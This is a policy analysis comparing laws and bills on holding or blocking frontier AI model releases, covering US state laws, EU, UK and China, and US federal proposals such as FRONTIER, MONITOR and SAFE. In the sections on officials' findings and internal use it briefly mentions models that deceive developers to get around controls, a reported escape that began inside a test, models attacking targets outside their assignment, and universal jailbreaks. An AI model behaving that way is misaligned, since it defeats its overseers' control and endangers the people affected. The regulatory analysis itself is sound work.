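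The RAISE Act that New York's legislature approved in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much closer to California's law. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the states' shift towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier and stronger California bill that that state's governor vetoed.

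Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of AI companies' safety practices when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). Annual audits will start in 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. They could expose a company that ignores its own framework, but an auditor who checks only compliance may have to pass a company that follows a weak framework.

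None of the three laws lets officials test a model before release or block its release because the model is dangerous. Congress could also override these laws.

### What one country's hold achieves

| Jurisdiction | Access before release? | Power to forbid release? | Finding required | Role of the developer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Documents from code signatories; access to the model itself is doubtful | Yes after launch; before launch, only through an untested interim power | For an interim order, an urgent risk and an apparent breach; for withdrawal, that it is necessary and appropriate | Indirect: the developer's own risk tiers determine its safeguards |
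| United Kingdom | Only by agreement | No | Not applicable | None in law |
| China | Yes, for public services that must file | Yes, for the same services | That the service fails the security or content requirements | None |
| California, New York, Illinois | No | No | For a penalty, a breach of the law or of the company's framework | Direct: it determines which published promises apply |

A hold by one of these governments would usually apply only within its borders. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. People elsewhere kept using it, and Italians could get around the block with software that disguised their location.

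A national block protects the privacy of most local users, but it does much less against cyberattacks because attackers can work from another country. If the Commission kept a hosted model out of Europe, a criminal elsewhere could use it to attack a German hospital, while the hospital's security staff could not use it to find their weak points. A regional hold could therefore leave Europeans less safe for a time, unless it exempted vetted defenders or led the developer to delay the model everywhere.

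The developer's home government can do more than a foreign government because it has authority over the company's staff, its computers and the stored weights. The American order against Fable 5 formally restricted only foreigners' access, yet it took the model offline worldwide. For American models, a binding hold from the US government would have far more effect than one from the EU or the UK.

The Commission may achieve more by demanding better safeguards than by removing a model. Running one set of classifiers for all customers is usually simpler than maintaining a separate European version, so a fix the Commission requires could protect people everywhere. The Commission's influence depends on developers wanting to stay in the European market.

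The Commission could make a company stop distributing an open-weight model in Europe, but copies would remain available elsewhere. Only an agreement that included China could delay the publication of most leading open-weight models. According to Uuk, Virkkunen is seeking wider cooperation through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, but these talks have not produced a common rule on release.

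## What a law on release holds would have to settle

Several proposals in Congress would let federal officials stop an AI model, but none would make a developer's High rating the trigger for a hold. They differ widely on how long a developer must wait, who tests the model and what officials must find before they can stop it.

The table compares five of them. The FRONTIER row describes the bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but the text was still unpublished a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast.

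| Proposal | Wait before release | Who tests | What lets officials stop a model | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | 30 days, which officials can extend by 30 | The NSA | The developer has not carried out the NSA's recommendations | Review comes before release |
| MONITOR Act | Until the model has approval | Independent verification organisations | The model lacks approval | Approval comes before release |
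| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Until the model meets federal standards | Government evaluators inside the company | The model fails the standards, or the Commerce Secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous | Tests come before internal use |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Emergency orders can stop it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Nobody | A serious incident has happened | Covers only systems offered to others |

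The terms for the American AI Security Act come from MeriTalk, those for MONITOR and SAFE from Hashim and colleagues, those for FRONTIER's emergency orders from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and those for the AI Kill Switch Act from Broadband Breakfast. The SAFE AI Act in the table is a House draft. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would lead the testing.

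MONITOR would bar the release of any advanced model without approval, while FRONTIER, at least as introduced, would allow every release unless the Commerce Secretary found that a catastrophe was imminent. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR, SAFE and the revised FRONTIER would all let the government block dangerous models, which makes the three sound more alike than they are. Their comparison also leaves out the American AI Security Act, which has the clearest timetable.

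### Defining the models

A company needs to know in advance whether the law covers its model. FRONTIER covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, a figure that officials could change by rule, according to Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. An earlier Senate bill, by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, uses the same figure and would require developers to submit such models to the Energy Department for testing before release. Under that bill, Congress would have to approve any new definition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would prevent an official from changing the threshold to benefit a favoured company, but Congress would probably be too slow to keep up with models that arrive every few weeks.

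The AI Kill Switch Act instead sets its thresholds in dollars. Training the system must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and an operator that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue test would exclude any new flagship model at launch, because nobody has earned anything from it yet. The bill might cover a successful model in its second year, but it could not be used to hold a model's release.

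A definition also has to address old models in new products, because new tools can raise a model's rating, as they did for ChatGPT agent. The American AI Security Act would require a new review after "substantial modifications", and FRONTIER directs officials to write criteria for such modifications. Those criteria should count new tools as well as new training.

Of the five, FRONTIER comes closest to using a developer's own rating. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework that sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. A High rating could therefore have legal force, since a developer that promised certain safeguards at that rating would break the law by releasing the model without them. But the developer would choose the thresholds and could reduce its duties by giving its models lower ratings.

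Hashim and colleagues say FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards. That is not entirely true of the July bill, which would require a new Commerce Department official to write rules that include minimum requirements for the frameworks (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). These requirements could prevent a framework with no substance, though they might not set a limit on acceptable risk.

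### Starting the review

A 30-day limit means little unless the law specifies when the 30 days begin. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would give the NSA its model along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. If officials could call the submission incomplete, they could delay the start for weeks. American drug regulators take up to 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. A law could list the required documents and give officials a few days to object if any are missing.

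If a developer submitted its model 30 days before the planned launch, a review that went well would not delay the launch. But the NSA would then be testing unfinished safeguards, and a later change might count as a substantial modification. Improving a classifier shouldn't restart the review, because developers would then have a reason to leave a weak one in place.

The law would also have to define "release." To preserve defenders' head start, it could let developers share a model with vetted users during the review, provided officials knew who those users were.

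### Choosing the testers

The NSA already applies the classified hacking benchmark under the June order, but it is a less natural choice for biology. Gottheimer's bill would also have the NSA examine whether a model could assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and as an electronic intelligence agency it would need other departments' help with that. The Energy Department, which Hawley and Blumenthal prefer, has national laboratories with large computers and staff cleared for weapons work. Splitting the review between the two would make sense if they worked at the same time and one of them had to make the final decision.

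MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private verifiers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than a law can. It also argues that under FRONTIER the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice. But the largest developers would themselves hire the verifiers, which raises the same doubts about independence as the White House Accord's auditors.

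The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government could assess models faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. That seems right for the next few years, though private verifiers would become more useful if dozens of companies built frontier models.

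The SAFE draft goes furthest by putting government evaluators inside the companies. They could watch a model develop over months, which would leave less to learn in a final review. They might also come to share the companies' views, so the law should rotate them between companies.

### What officials must find

Even if testers found a universal jailbreak that gets High-level hacking help from a model, FRONTIER would require the Commerce Secretary to show an *imminent* catastrophic risk. A developer could reply that nobody is known to be planning an attack, and might win. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

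The SAFE draft would let the Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. That power would cover the jailbreak, but it would also let an official stop a model for reasons that no test supports. The American AI Security Act makes release conditional on carrying out the NSA's recommendations. Without a limit on what it may recommend, the NSA could ask for something no developer can do, such as blocking every narrow jailbreak.

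A workable standard would probably name the failures that justify a hold. Officials could stop a release if they had repeatedly obtained dangerous help from the model despite its finished safeguards, if the weights were poorly protected, or if the model attacked targets outside its assignment in a realistic test. A second team could try to reproduce each finding, and the developer would know what to fix.

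The law must also specify who has to prove what. Under an approval system like MONITOR, the developer must show that the model is acceptable, so unresolved doubts delay its release. If officials instead need a finding to block a model, it can be released while doubts remain. This choice matters most for biological risk, because the evidence there is so often inconclusive.

Companies would need a way to contest a block. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let a company challenge one in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). An ordinary lawsuit could outlast the model's commercial life, and restraining speech in advance raises constitutional problems. Both are reasons to hold a hearing within days. Much of the evidence would be classified. The law could require each developer to have a few employees with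 security clearances who can see it, so that no company has to answer an unexplained order, as Anthropic said it did in June.

### One model under three bills

Suppose an American developer has a hosted model that it rates High for both cyber and biological risk. The developer hands the model over on 1 September 2028, the day it would otherwise launch it. If Congress passed a law early in 2027, most of the rules would be in force by then.

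| Bill | Earliest release | What could delay it further |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 1 September 2028 | An emergency order |
| American AI Security Act | 1 October 2028, if the NSA uses its full 30 days | An extension to 31 October; time to carry out recommendations |
| MONITOR Act | The day the model gets approval | A slow review, or a refusal |

Suppose the NSA finds a jailbreak during its review under the American AI Security Act, and the developer needs three weeks to fix it. The model would come out on 22 October, or on 21 November if the NSA also used its extension. The repair could take much longer, so the 60-day limit applies only to the NSA's review, not to the whole delay. If the NSA had finished nothing by its deadline, the developer could launch without any recommendations to follow.

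No such date is possible for MONITOR, because Hashim and colleagues mention no deadline for a decision. Without a deadline, the same approval rule could mean a wait of two weeks or six months.

The High rating changes none of these dates. If the developer had rated the model below High, the NSA would still have its 30 days and MONITOR would still require approval, as long as the model met the legal definition. This removes most of the incentive to give a low rating. A lower rating could help the developer only under FRONTIER, by reducing what the developer's own framework requires.

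### If the government is late

A review that lapses at a deadline protects the public only if testers can finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly says that another proposal's pre-release check would have real force only if CAISI could keep up with every frontier release.

Suppose five companies together release a new frontier model every ten days, roughly the pace of 2026, and a testing team needs 15 days (an invented figure) to review each one. The team would finish two reviews for every three models that arrive. If the law set a deadline for reviews, about one model in three would eventually be released without a completed review. If the law required approval and set no deadline, about 12 models would be waiting after a year, and the next one submitted would wait about six months for its review to begin.

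More testers would fix either problem. The NSA's budget is secret, so the public cannot tell whether it has enough of them, but CAISI clearly does not. Apollo Research is sending six evaluators to OpenAI. Putting that many inside each of five companies would take 30 people. If each cost $300,000 a year (an invented figure), they would use $9 million of CAISI's $10 million budget.

Congress has considered giving the centre more. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a draft bill in June would have authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, though Congress would have had to pass a second law to provide the funds. The draft would also have given the centre the formal congressional authorisation it lacks. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee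 approved a separate bill that month to establish the centre in law.

Fees could also help fund the regulator. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, wants AI companies to hold federal charters and would use charter fees to cover part of the budget of the authority that manages testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her framework, which she has not yet introduced as a bill, would also require federal approval before companies release high-risk systems. Fee revenue would grow with the industry, but a regulator that depends on it may hesitate to close down a company that pays a lot.

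A bill can easily neglect the people who must carry it out, as FRONTIER does. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July version creates the responsible Commerce official in a single line of its definitions. That official would have 180 days for each of three sets of rules, including those for licensing the private verifiers. The verifiers could hardly start work before the licensing rules were issued, and any who needed classified information might wait months more for clearances.

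Computing power looks like a smaller obstacle, at least for cyber. A hundred runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on UK AISI's hardest simulated network would cost about $17,000. Building such a network takes months, so a 30-day review is realistic only if testers build their tests beforehand and keep replacing the ones that models can reliably pass. That requires a permanent staff rather than a new team for each model.

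A sensible law would let hosted models launch once the review deadline passes, but it would keep weights unpublished until the review is finished, because nobody can take them back after publication. It would also let a court end an unreasonable delay.

### Internal use and open weights

The SAFE draft is the only one of the five that would routinely test models before a company uses them internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain in capability and require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development and with models that build their successors. That is true among the three bills they compare, but Sanders and Casar had already proposed stopping advanced development altogether.

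FRONTIER's emergency orders could suspend development or internal use. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls only if the deception happens outside a designed evaluation. The sponsor's summary includes no such limit for loss of control, so an escape like the one in July, which began inside a test, could still be reportable.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Developers of open-weight models can't shut down downloaded copies, so any developer whose model the law covered would have to stop publishing weights or rely on an exemption. People seriously disagree about whether developers should be allowed to publish weights, so Congress should decide the question openly rather than ban publication by accident.

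MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. The bill would not stop attackers from obtaining those models.

### Stronger state laws

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. FRONTIER, as introduced, would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The June draft it grew out of would have overridden, for three years, state rules on how companies build models. According to Trahan's office, the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters under that plan (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

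Trahan's November summary reverses much of this. The federal rules would become a minimum, and states could keep more protective laws. Hashim and colleagues report that MONITOR and SAFE would also leave stronger state laws in place, but the Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws, according to Stan. Representative Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, has said he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

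California may soon test the difference. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the state unveiled proposals in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories. Monitors resemble outside audits, so the July version of FRONTIER might have blocked them, while Trahan's revision would probably allow them. A state law that made developers wait for a test before releasing a model fits less clearly into any of the three areas, and courts would have to decide whether the July wording covered it.

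A federal minimum would burden companies if states set longer holds. If California required 90 days and Congress 30, a developer based in San Francisco might wait 90 days before releasing a model anywhere, and California would in effect set the national timetable. Congress could let states demand stronger safeguards and heavier penalties but keep a single federal review period. That would preserve most of what the states have enacted, since none of the three state laws contains a hold.

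### Where the bills stand

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Introduced on 10 November; sent to House Energy and Commerce and House Intelligence |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Introduced on 23 July; sent to House Homeland Security |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Introduced on 23 July; sent to House Energy and Commerce and House Science |
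| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | Summary published on 19 November |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Unveiled in the Senate in the week ending 4 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Discussion draft |
| Senate negotiators' draft | John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | No published text in mid-September |

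SAFE is the only bipartisan bill among the three that Hashim and colleagues compare, but Gottheimer and Lieu also have Republican co-sponsors. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's revision. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) judged in October that the Senate negotiators were a long way from a deal. The negotiators disagree over who would run the safety tests.

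Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill not enacted by then lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings.

The change brings several supporters of stricter rules closer to power. Lieu joins the House leadership. Senator Maria Cantwell, who could chair the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed in October that independent auditors verify developers' safeguards before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Beyer and Moran will help lead a new bipartisan group of House members that plans to write AI bills. The party still has to choose among several plans, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied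 against a special AI panel that would take over part of their work.

Democrats will also need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate and the party will have 56. President Trump, whose June order rules out mandatory licensing under its own framework, can veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need 11 more votes in the Senate and 31 more than their 259 in a full House.

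A new law would also take time to apply. The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. At the 2026 pace, each leading laboratory would release about 11 more frontier models in that time.
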